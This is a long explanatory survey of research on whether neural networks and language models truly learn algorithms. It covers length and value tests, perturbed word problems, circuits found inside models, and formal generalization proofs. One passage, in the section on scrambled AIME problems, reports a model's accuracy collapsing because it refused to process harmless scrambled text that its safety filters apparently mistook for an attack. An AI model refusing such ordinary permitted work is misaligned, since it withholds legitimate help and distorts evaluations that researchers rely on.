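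The researchers tested this on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 items. With changes recorded, the networks could tell whether a string up to twice the training length had an even number of ones. With signposts, they could track rearrangements of five objects over sequences up to 1.7 times the training length. These figures come from the three best runs for each design, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer inputs, so an average run may do worse.

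Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also prompted with five worked examples and tested on problems of 10 to 30 items. Adding numbers as markers generally improved accuracy on both logical formulas and rearrangements, especially at the longer lengths. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without writing any steps. All three did better when comments in the code recorded each change. These models are well behind current ones, but their results show that the result of a length test can depend on the format of the problem as well as on the model.

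### Changed names, larger numbers and scrambled text

Most perturbation tests of language models use word problems. GSM-Symbolic replaces the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, but keeps their structure. The new answer depends on the new numbers, so this is a label-tracking change. Another version adds an irrelevant sentence, which leaves the answer the same. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), the original study found that changing only names and numbers reduced accuracy by up to 15%, while adding an irrelevant sentence reduced it by up to 65%. The original researchers concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

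Those results are from 2024, and later models perform much more consistently when names and numbers change. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems.

| Condition | Original problems | Changed problems | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
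| Writing one program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Writing and running code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

The differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant. Many of the 1,000 pairs also share the same original problem, so the test has fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

One problem shows how hard it is to ensure that a question has only one correct answer. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The total number of cannolis and corns is 200 if "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he just bought, and 240 if it means the 100 he now has. The two conditions that used code failed on 9 of 11 changed versions of this problem, while reasoning in text failed on 2. Some of those failures may reflect a different reading of the sentence.

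Larger numbers used to be a more serious obstacle. Kutakh reports that on GSM-Hard, an older collection that puts large numbers into GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by about 70% for models that reasoned in text but by 14% for those that ran code. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes GSM-Ranges, which varies the size of the numbers over several orders of magnitude. Ni treats this as a test of length generalization, because larger numbers have more digits. The perfect scores on 20-digit products suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models when the numbers in a word problem grow.

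Other researchers keep the numbers the same and scramble the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students. For example, one change reversed the letters in each word, and another mixed in the text of a second problem. The researchers told the model how to undo the change, and the model then reasoned in text.

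Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two smaller models with open weights. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attack. These refusals provide no evidence about whether the model could solve the problems.

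Models can also fail on scrambled problems because they have trouble unscrambling the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but only 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns.

In all these tests, researchers chose the changes in advance and did not search for the change most likely to make a particular model fail. For NeuroSAT, changes found by such a search were far more damaging than random changes of the same size. The small drops for the better models are therefore stronger evidence that they tolerate ordinary variation than that they generalize adversarially.

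### What running a program tests

A model with tools can sort a million numbers by writing one line of Python. The result will be right, but mostly because Python's sorting routine can handle a list that long. Markeeva and colleagues switched tools off for this reason, and noted that programs for textbook algorithms are common on GitHub and that models have probably seen them in training.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured how much of the benefit of tools comes from writing a program and how much from running it. They used 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph algorithms and hard optimization problems. Six models solved each problem in three ways:

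- They reasoned in ordinary language and were right 17.2% of the time.
- They wrote a program and worked through it themselves in text, and were right 17.4% of the time.
- They wrote a program and a computer ran it, which gave the right answer 48.8% of the time.

Writing the solution as code made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. In 33.1% of cases, the program gave the right answer when a computer ran it, but the model got the wrong answer when it worked through the same program. The opposite happened in 1.6% of cases. When a program was correct for the given problem, the model carried it out correctly only about a third of the time.

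The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini but none of the strongest models of 2026. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller test of stronger models. The size of the gap may have changed, though, since current models make far fewer mistakes in long calculations.

A correct program, which anyone can inspect, is good evidence that a model can state the rule, but not that it can carry out the rule reliably. Once the program is right, longer lists and larger numbers mainly test the computer that runs it. Changes to the wording still test the model, because it has to turn the problem into code. Running code gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no advantage on the changed word problems. The model also has to use the tool properly. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got some long sums wrong with code available, because it either didn't run any code or miscopied the result.

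## Would passing all three tests rule out a lookup table?

The length test alone rules out a literal lookup table. If every stored list has eight numbers, none of them matches a list of 64. But a network could pass all three tests by learning something that is neither a table nor the right algorithm.

### How many lists would a table need?

In the balanced-partition task that Hashemi and colleagues used, the training inputs are sorted lists of eight integers from 1 to 10. A sorted list depends only on how often each value occurs, which makes the possible lists easy to count. With the values 1 to 3, let a dot stand for an item and a bar for the move to the next value, so that 1, 1, 3 becomes ••||•. A list of $n$ items from $v$ values has $n$ dots and $v-1$ bars, and each choice of places for the dots gives a different list. The number of lists is therefore

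$$\binom{n+v-1}{n}.$$

| Items | Values | Possible sorted lists |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 10 | 24,310 |
| 8 | 11 to 21 | 43,758 |
| 8 | 11 to 100 | about 145 billion |
| 64 | 1 to 10 | about 97 billion |

The 100,000 training examples average about four for each of the 24,310 possible lists, but the lists are not equally likely, because eight different numbers can appear in 40,320 orders before sorting and eight 1s in only one. If the integers are independent and equally likely, 100,000 examples contain about 19,000 of the possible lists. The missing lists are mostly rare, so a network that had only memorized a table of those 19,000 could still score about 96% on fresh in-distribution lists.

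At length 64, most random lists contain each value about six times, so again some lists are much more likely than others. But a table of 100,000 such lists would contain only about one in a thousand new lists, so memorising would fail at this length even if the network had been trained on long lists.

Several of the value tests used the range 11 to 21, which allows few enough lists to memorise. A lookup table fails those tests only because none of the lists were in the training data. If the training and test ranges overlap, or if nobody knows what was in the training data, the small number of possible lists weakens the test.

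Networks do sometimes memorise. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 31. They held back 40% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers for testing. Every network learned its training pairs perfectly, but the networks trained with some methods never learned to answer the held-back pairs.

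### Five things a network might have learned

Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number, and a network gives the right answers on its training lists. It may have learned one of the following:

- An exact table, which stores the training lists with their answers.
- A nearest-case table, which answers an unfamiliar list by copying the answer of the most similar stored one. For 3, 7, 1, 9 it might find 3, 7, 1, 8 and return 3.
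- A collection of heuristics, each of which works for some lists, such as "if there are two 1s, the answer is 1".
- The right rule within a limited range, for example up to 100 items or up to the number 50.
- A correct algorithm other than the intended one, such as sorting the list instead of scanning it.

The table below assumes a nearly perfect score on each test. A score of 68% would exclude much less.

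| What the network learned | Longer lists | New values | Perturbed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | Excluded, because no stored list has the new length | Excluded if every test list contains a new value, because no stored list then matches | Often survives, because a slightly changed list may be another stored list |
| Nearest-case table | Excluded unless most long lists share an answer or resemble a short list with the same answer | Excluded if answers grow with the values, because the closest stored list has smaller numbers and a smaller answer | Excluded if the change alters the answer and the changed list is not stored |
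| Heuristics | Excluded if they depend on the number of items, but "two 1s" works more often on long lists | Excluded if they depend on particular numbers, but a rule about last digits may still work | A search may find lists on which they give the wrong answer, but random changes can miss these |
| Right rule, limited range | Excluded only if the lists are longer than its limit | Excluded only if the values are beyond its limit | Survives if the changed lists stay within its limits |
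| Another correct algorithm | Survives, because its answers are right | Survives, because its answers are right | Survives, because its answers are right |

A rule could also pass the length test and the value test but fail on lists that are both long and full of new values.

No test of outputs can exclude another correct algorithm, so researchers have to look inside the network.

### A network that sorted too early

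In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) looked inside the standard CLRS network after training it on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. Training rewarded it for getting the final order right and for matching the hints. Over 1,000 training steps, the error on the final order fell quickly, while the error on the hints barely changed.

The network updates its internal state step by step, and a decoder turns the last state into a sorted order. The researchers applied the same decoder to the network's earlier states for 64 lists, without changing the computation. They compared the results with the step at which insertion sort would have finished.

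| Step | Lists the decoder could already sort | Lists insertion sort had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 0 |
| 14 | not compared | 5 of 64 |
| 15 | not compared | 64 of 64 |

Insertion sort places one number at a time, so it can't normally have the full order of 16 numbers after four steps. Together with the poor hint predictions, this is strong evidence that the network was not following insertion sort.

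Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that it is not evidence of what the network did instead, partly because they used the decoder at steps where it doesn't normally operate. The network may have sorted by counting. Every node receives messages from all the others, so each node could count how many numbers are smaller than its own. In 3, 7, 1, 9, two numbers are smaller than 7, so 7 belongs in third place. Counting would be a correct sorting algorithm, and a network that used it could pass every test that checks only its answers.

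Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the behaviour a shortcut. That term is fair if the aim was to learn insertion sort, and the behaviour led them to build a second network whose design forces it to follow the intended steps. If the aim was only to sort, a faster method isn't a fault unless it fails on other lists, and this experiment used only lists of the training length.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. To find the components involved, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from another problem and checked whether the answer changed. The components they identified in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of its performance.

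In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough for correct answers. A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward layer. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron was active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. The answer 158 came from the combined small contributions of these neurons, with no single neuron determining it.

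To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

The models' mistakes fit this account. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the problems they got wrong than to the problems they got right, but those heuristics gave somewhat less total support to the correct answer. Such errors could be hard to find with a few random tests, because nothing obvious distinguishes the problems where the support is too weak.

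Whether a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm depends partly on how well they combine. "The answer is between 150 and 159" and "the answer ends in 8" are each incomplete, but together they give 158. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the categories of heuristic themselves may have imposed human ideas on the network. They also studied models that read several digits as one token, and suggest that a model reading single digits might work differently.

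### A more orderly picture of addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found more order in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August, and found that it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from the months question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying in the other direction made it answer February.

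Only 28 neurons in one layer did much of this computation, whether the problem involved months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of this type in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the group with cycle 2 indicates an even number, the group with cycle 20 indicates 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and the group with cycle 50 indicates 22 or 72. Only 22 is consistent with all the groups. A neuron that responds to even sums is one part of a systematic method here, although it looks like a separate heuristic when examined alone.

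This means a list of simple patterns is not enough to show that a model lacks an algorithm. But it doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied subtraction, multiplication and division and found many neurons specific to one operation.

The method is also limited because all six cycles divide 100 evenly, so they give the same pattern for 14 and 114. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum from a months question into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Other parts of the model may track the hundreds in ordinary addition, but the researchers tested only numbers up to 100. The rule they found could be correct for just a limited range of numbers.

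*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this discovery to argue that evidence from inside a model can justify trusting it on unseen cases. The argument holds only if the same circuit is still active and still controls the answer in those cases. Finding a circuit on small sums doesn't guarantee this for large ones, so researchers still need tests on new inputs.

### Do two circuits mean two algorithms?

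*Modular addition*, or addition on a cycle, is the best-studied case of an algorithm inside a small network. On a clock face, 8 + 7 = 3. Each number corresponds to an angle, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The angles add up to 450 degrees, one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

In 2023, one group of researchers concluded that a trained transformer added angles in this way. Another group then reported that some networks instead added the two points on the circle as vectors. The two methods became known as the *Clock* and the *Pizza*, and they seemed to show that the same task and data could produce different algorithms.

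Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They found that groups of neurons in both the original Clock and Pizza networks had nearly identical, disc-shaped patterns of activity. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, went further and described all these networks as versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 35 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 4 when divided by 7, it must be 18. The networks' version is similar but less exact. Each group of neurons gives strong support to a set of answers around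 the right one, spaced at regular steps along the cycle, and only the right answer gets strong support from every group.

Networks that share this method can implement it differently. Sager and colleagues found that ordinary training spread the computation over the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, and that equalising the strength of the training signal across neurons raised this to 254. Test accuracy was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The more widely spread version was more robust to losing neurons, but the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast.

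These findings make the last row of the table of rivals less clear-cut, because whether two networks have learned different algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs for breadth-first search, one using a linked list and the other a queue. The two programs carry out the same algorithm, although their machine code differs.

### Any finite set of results fits many rules

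Whatever tests a network passes, infinitely many rules would have given the same results. Let $f$ be the correct function and $T$ the finite set of inputs that researchers have tried. Then the function

$$g(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

passes every test, and replacing the 0 with any other number gives another function that does too. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Kripke's "quus", which matches addition only below 57, is an example, and so is a sorting rule that reverses every list of more than a million items.

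One reply is that a network has a disposition to answer in a certain way even on inputs nobody has tried. Barman and colleagues object that this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to justify the claim that the disposition is to add and not to "quadd". That objection has force as an argument about what people mean by "plus", but it matters less when researchers test a network, because they already know which function they want. The network's weights and code determine its answer to every input, so there is a fact about whether it computes that function, even though the tests don't fully reveal it.

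Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its members' use of a word. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark can't provide this continuing correction, because it is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases.

They also suggest looking at how a model fails. Someone who knows the rule for addition should make gradually more slips as the numbers get longer, because of limits such as memory. In their experiments, models were almost perfect up to the number of digits in training, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research moved the collapse to longer numbers but did not prevent it. A sudden collapse is good evidence that a model has learned a rule with a limited range. A gradual decline is weaker evidence that it has learned the right rule, since the accuracy of a model using a set of heuristics could also decline gradually.

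### How far do capacity and simplicity help?

A network is too small to contain most of the infinitely many rival rules. One transformer layer of width 64, with the usual proportions, has about 50,000 parameters, which hold 1.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A table with an arbitrary yes or no for every sorted list of 64 whole numbers from 1 to 10 would need 97 billion bits. If such a network gives the right answer for nearly all those lists, it must be using some regularity in the problem.

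The same calculation is weaker evidence against a lookup table in a large language model. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, which is in principle enough to store the table. But it still would not have seen the billions of training examples needed to fill it.

Limited capacity also doesn't exclude rules that are short but wrong. "Sort the list, unless it has more than a million items" takes hardly more space than "sort the list". To exclude the first rule, one has to assume, as Kraus and colleagues do, that training prefers the simpler of two rules that fit the data. Real training is less predictable, as the networks that memorised modular addition illustrate.

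Which function is simplest also depends on the network's built-in operations. For a ReLU network, a straight line is simpler than a parabola, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong extension of multiplication beyond the training data. The argument from simplicity is stronger when the target algorithm is close to those built-in operations.

Even an ideal learner that always chose the simplest rule might need very long examples. A short description can name an enormous number, such as $10^{100}$, so two short rules can agree on every list up to that length and then differ. More generally, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for C-RASP, a variant of the transformer-like language RASP, no computable bound exists on the training length needed to guarantee correct answers at every greater length. *Quantitative Generalization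 Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains that the required length can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size.

The result concerns the worst case, and in experiments C-RASP has been good at predicting which tasks transformers extend to new lengths. Yang and colleagues did find a computable bound for a restricted version of the language, which corresponds to transformers with fixed numerical precision. That bound is exponential, and they proved that it can't be improved in general. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a bound on the number of examples that is exponential in the size of the smallest suitable program. If a bound doubled with each symbol in the program, a program of 40 symbols could require about a trillion examples.

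A stronger assumption than simplicity can make long examples unnecessary. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that give the same result whether certain values are removed from the input beforehand or from the output afterwards. Sorting is one example, since 3, 7, 1, 9 becomes 1, 3, 9 whether the 7 is removed before or after sorting.

Lewis and colleagues proved that the outputs of such a function on lists with only two different values determine its outputs on all longer lists. For example, the two-value parts of the list 3, 1, 2 sort into (1, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 2). The 1 comes first in both parts that contain it, so it must come first in the full output. The 2 comes before the 3 in the remaining part, so the output is 1, 2, 3.

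A network known to have this symmetry could not be following a sorting rule that changed its behaviour only for lists with many different values. But the symmetry is itself a claim about infinitely many lists, and Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could doubt it in the same way. It also doesn't hold for every task, such as finding the second smallest number in a list. For 3, 7, 1, 9, the answer is 3. Removing 3 from the answer leaves nothing, while removing it from the list first makes the answer 7.

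## Can a proof show what the tests cannot?

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of test results, but a particular network can compute only some of them. Two examples are enough to identify a function if we know it is a straight line. Similarly, researchers who know exactly which rules a network can compute can sometimes prove that a few correct answers eliminate all but the right one. Such a proof covers every input in a stated class, including longer inputs, larger numbers and perturbed inputs.

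### Eight graphs that fix one Bellman-Ford step

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, gave a proof of this kind for Bellman-Ford, in which each node repeatedly checks whether a route through a neighbour is shorter. Their simplest network has five adjustable numbers, $p$, $q$, $r$, $b$ and $c$, and updates the distance estimate $d_v$ of each node as follows:

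$$d_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p\,d_u+q\,w_{uv}+b\big)+c\Big).$$

The minimum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, with an edge of length 0 from $v$ to itself. A large number $\beta$ stands for infinity. If $p=q=2$, $r=\tfrac12$ and $b=c=0$, the halving cancels the doubling, and the network carries out one Bellman-Ford step exactly.

Four of the eight training graphs have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, from the source to a node whose estimate is still $\beta$. After one step, that node's estimate should equal the edge length $\ell$. The network's formula leaves three possibilities:

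- If the minimum picks the node's own estimate, the output is the same for every edge length, so it is right for at most one graph.
- If the inner ReLU returns zero, the output is again the same for every edge length, so it is right for at most one more.
- On at least two graphs, the output must therefore be the straight line $rq\,\ell+(rb+c)$. A line that equals $\ell$ at two different lengths has $rq=1$ and $rb+c=0$.

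The other four graphs have an edge of length 10, 12, 14 or 16 followed by an edge of length 0, and the middle node already has its correct distance. The same argument then gives $rp=1$.

One wrong rule would still fit all the nodes considered so far. With $p=q=r=1$, $b=-1$ and $c=1$, the network returns 1 for any distance below 1 and the correct value for all others. But it changes the source's distance from 0 to 1, which counts as an error in training. A network whose output is correct at every node of the eight graphs must therefore carry out one Bellman-Ford step correctly on every graph whose edge lengths add up to less than $\beta$.

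The result also tolerates small errors. If the network is within $\varepsilon/20$ of the right answer at every node of the eight graphs, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, then on any other graph in the class

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,d_v^*-\varepsilon\ \le\ d_v'\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)\,d_v^*+\varepsilon,$$

where $d_v^*$ is the correct result of the step. Training errors below 0.005, for example, guarantee that an estimate that should be 1,000 comes out between 899.9 and 1,100.1.

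### What the sparsity penalty adds

A network with thousands of parameters could fit the same graphs in many other ways. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty $\eta$ for every parameter that is not zero:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average error}+\eta\cdot(\text{number of non-zero parameters}).$$

Their larger network has $L$ layers. Each layer takes a minimum over neighbours and contains feed-forward parts that are $m$ layers deep. The network can carry out $K$ Bellman-Ford steps with only $mL+mK+K$ non-zero parameters. The researchers constructed a small training set, mostly paths of $K+1$ edges, that no network of this design can fit with fewer. At the lowest possible loss, the network has no spare parameters to compute anything else.

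Let $M$ be the number of nodes in the training graphs that already have a finite distance estimate or can get one. The main theorem applies to a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, where

$$0<\varepsilon<\eta<\frac{1}{2M(mL+mK+K)}.$$

For every node of every graph whose edge lengths add up to less than $\beta$, the output $h_v$ then satisfies

$$(1-M\varepsilon)\,d_v^{(K)}\ \le\ h_v\ \le\ (1+M\varepsilon)\,d_v^{(K)},$$

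where $d_v^{(K)}$ is the correct estimate after $K$ steps. For two steps in a two-layer network with two-layer feed-forward parts, $mL+mK+K$ is 10. The conditions then keep $M\varepsilon$ below 1/20, so every output is within 5% of the right one.

This bound doesn't grow with the number of nodes, but errors can build up on paths with more than $K$ edges, which require running the network repeatedly. If each pass can make distances 1% too long, 100 passes can make them 170% too long, since $1.01^{100}\approx 2.7$. A small error in distance can also lead to the wrong route. If two routes have lengths 100 and 101, a network with errors of up to 1% may assign the longer one a smaller distance.

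In the experiments, the researchers penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values, because gradient descent can't work directly with a count of non-zero parameters. They trained a two-layer network on a few small graphs and measured its average relative error on random graphs with about five neighbours per node. They also ran the network three times in a row to get six steps.

| Nodes | No penalty, two steps | No penalty, six steps | Penalty, two steps | Penalty, six steps |
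|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 6.17% | 0.36% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 8.81% | 0.36% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.83% | 9.51% | 0.35% | 0.41% |

Neither network got much worse at two steps as the graphs grew, so testing only on larger graphs would not have revealed the main difference between them. On 1,000-node graphs, repeated use raised the error of the network without the penalty about fivefold but barely changed the error of the network with it.

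The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach a low enough loss. But researchers know the minimum loss in advance, because it is $\eta$ times the smallest possible number of non-zero parameters. They can therefore check whether a trained network meets the theorem's conditions, and Nerem and colleagues report that theirs did.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the approach to minimum spanning trees and to dynamic programs such as knapsack. Their general argument limits how steeply the network's output can change. Choose training inputs so densely that every possible input $x$ is close to some training input $x_i$. The error of the network $f$ against the correct function $f^*$ then satisfies

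$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

If both functions change by at most 3 per unit of distance, every input is within 0.01 of a training input, and the training error is at most 0.02, the total error is at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.08. With a suitable measure of distance between graphs, a finite training set can cover graphs of every size, but only if the numbers attached to the graphs stay within bounds. This version is therefore mainly a guarantee about size. Wittig and colleagues also proved that standard message-passing networks can't learn some graph tasks from any training set.

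### Checking every transition

An approximately correct network can accumulate errors over many steps, as some of the breadth-first search networks did in their unrounded hidden states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) prevented this in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* by rounding everything their network stores about a node or an edge to one of a fixed, finite set of states after every step.

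Each attention head selects a single neighbour instead of averaging, so it passes on one message however many neighbours a node has. The network keeps edge lengths and other numbers separate from the states. These numbers can affect which neighbour a node selects only by breaking ties between neighbours whose states have equal priority. The network selects whether to keep a number, increase it by one, or send it to a neighbour to be added, but ordinary code does the arithmetic.

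If a network has finitely many states and messages, researchers can list every case. In a simplified breadth-first search, a node is either reached or unreached, and so is the neighbour whose message it receives, which gives four combinations. The node should stay unreached only if both are unreached. If the network gets all four combinations right and always selects a reached neighbour when there is one, it will be right at every step on a graph of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the transitions and attention preferences of their trained networks by hand in this way.

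The discrete network trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, with the algorithm's intermediate states as targets, and was tested on graphs of up to 1,600. On all six tasks, which included depth-first search and shortest paths, it got every node of every test graph right with all five seeds. An ordinary graph network, PGN, predicted 84.5% of nodes correctly on the largest shortest-path graphs but solved no graph completely. Without its rounding, the discrete network did no better than ordinary graph networks.

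The researchers also trained the network on breadth-first search without intermediate targets, but it never reached a perfect score. It tended to use its $k$ available states to number the layers of nodes around the source, and this method failed beyond layer $k$.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete design to insertion sort after finding that the standard network did not follow the algorithm's steps. They arranged the list as a chain and gave each position one of six states, such as "left element of the current comparison" or "no role at present". The network learned when to swap neighbouring numbers and how to move the roles. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers.

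This success depended on one additional training signal. An extra node gathers information from the whole chain, and the researchers trained it to predict whether the number being inserted had reached its place. Without that signal, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. It still received the correct states and numbers as targets at every step, but training did not teach it to use the information available to it.

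The network also received the result of every comparison between neighbours, so it never had to learn to compare numbers, and a value test would not show whether it could.

The perfect scores at lengths 64 and 128 don't prove that the network works at all lengths. The extra node uses softmax to average over every edge in the chain, and its softmax scores are bounded because there are only finitely many kinds of edge. At some greater length, dispersion could therefore make the network miss the end of an insertion.

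### A 280-parameter transformer for logical formulas

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer for logical formulas made of 1 (true), 0 (false), AND, OR and NOT. It repeatedly replaces the most deeply nested parts of the formula with their values:

((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) → (1 AND 1) → 1.

The transformer finds those parts by adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one. Attention then gathers the symbols inside each innermost pair of brackets, and a small feed-forward network computes their value. A formula with brackets nested $d$ deep takes $d$ rounds, and the transformer stops when no brackets are left.

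The researchers proved that the design, with 280 parameters set by hand, evaluates every fully bracketed formula correctly, whatever its length or depth. They then trained the same design from random starting weights on formulas nested one or two deep. Nine of ten runs converged, and those nine made no errors on test formulas at depths 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 symbols. Larger versions for arithmetic modulo 10 and for nested list operations also made no errors in the runs that converged.

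The proof covers the hand-set parameters, while the evidence for the trained networks comes from tests. Training exactly recovered the hand-set rule for counting brackets but often produced different attention weights. It still looks feasible to check a trained network completely, because the innermost brackets can contain only eight combinations if order doesn't matter. NOT can appear with either of two values, and AND and OR can each appear with any of three pairs of values.

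The result depends heavily on the design. Ito and colleagues used the same short formulas to train standard transformers that apply one layer repeatedly. At depth 3, these models were between 50% and 61% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. But the special design needs every bracket in the input, and it does not directly support long addition, in which a carry may travel through many columns.

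### What the arithmetic certificate covers

Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad with ten language models on long sums and products. Sketchpad combines a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with ordinary code. The model works on a digital sheet of squared paper. At each step it receives an operation and three cells, usually one column of the calculation, and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The code writes these down and moves to the next cells. The model has no access to its earlier steps.

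To add 478 and 256, the model first receives 8 and 6 and returns 4 with a carry of 1. It then receives 7, 5 and the carry, and returns 3 with another carry. From 4, 2 and the carry it returns 7, which completes 734. A thousand-digit sum has more columns, but each is one of the same 242 combinations. Including multiplication, division and the other procedures, the model can receive 2,446 combinations.

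Mohsenvand used the proof checker Lean to prove that if the model is right on all 2,446 combinations, it carries out these procedures exactly at every length. After training on all the combinations, the model got every one right. Ordinary sums would have been a less thorough test, since nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition cases. In the comparison with language models, Sketchpad solved all 220 problems, three more than the best of the others.

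The certificate applies to the model's individual steps on the device that ran the check. The correct answer always had the highest score, by at least 3.02, so no answer will change if every score shifts by less than 1.51. Larger shifts can change an answer. For example, compressing an earlier version of the model to 4-bit numbers turned one correct answer's lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9.

The certificate doesn't cover the code that lays out the problem, moves between cells and runs the outer loops of division. Mohsenvand's Lean proof assumes that this code presents only the listed combinations and that the written procedures are correct. The certificate also doesn't cover translating a question into a calculation. A version of the model trained for conversation wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems.

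Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests is enough if the model can read its earlier steps, as language models do when they reason in text. The proof constructs a model with one attention head that adds to the score of a wrong answer. If every earlier token counts, the head adds

$$\frac{4Rn}{e^c+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier tokens, $R$ is the correct answer's lead and $c$ is a fixed number. With $e^c=305$, the addition stays below $R$ up to 101 tokens and exceeds it at 102. This model would pass every test of up to 100 tokens and then fail, and for any longer set of tests a different $c$ would delay the failure past its end. The theorem doesn't show that any actual language model has such a fault, only that tests of its answers can't rule one out.

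### How long must training examples be?

A guarantee doesn't always require a design specific to one algorithm. Suppose we know only that the correct rule is some program of limited size in a given language. There are finitely many such programs, and any two that compute different functions have a shortest input on which they disagree. Let $N$ be the length of the longest of these inputs. A learner that has seen the right answers for all inputs up to length $N$ can discard every wrong program. Yang and colleagues call $N$, as a function of program size, the *length complexity*.

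Although $N$ always exists, a learner that can't calculate it won't know when to stop. E. M. Gold distinguished two related kinds of learning in 1967. In *identification in the limit*, the learner's guesses eventually stop changing, but the learner may never know that its latest guess is final. In *finite identification*, the learner stops after finitely many examples with an answer certain to be right. Chen, Ma and Li proved in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) that when the learner knows a limit on the program's size, finite identification is possible exactly when a computable bound on $N$ exists.

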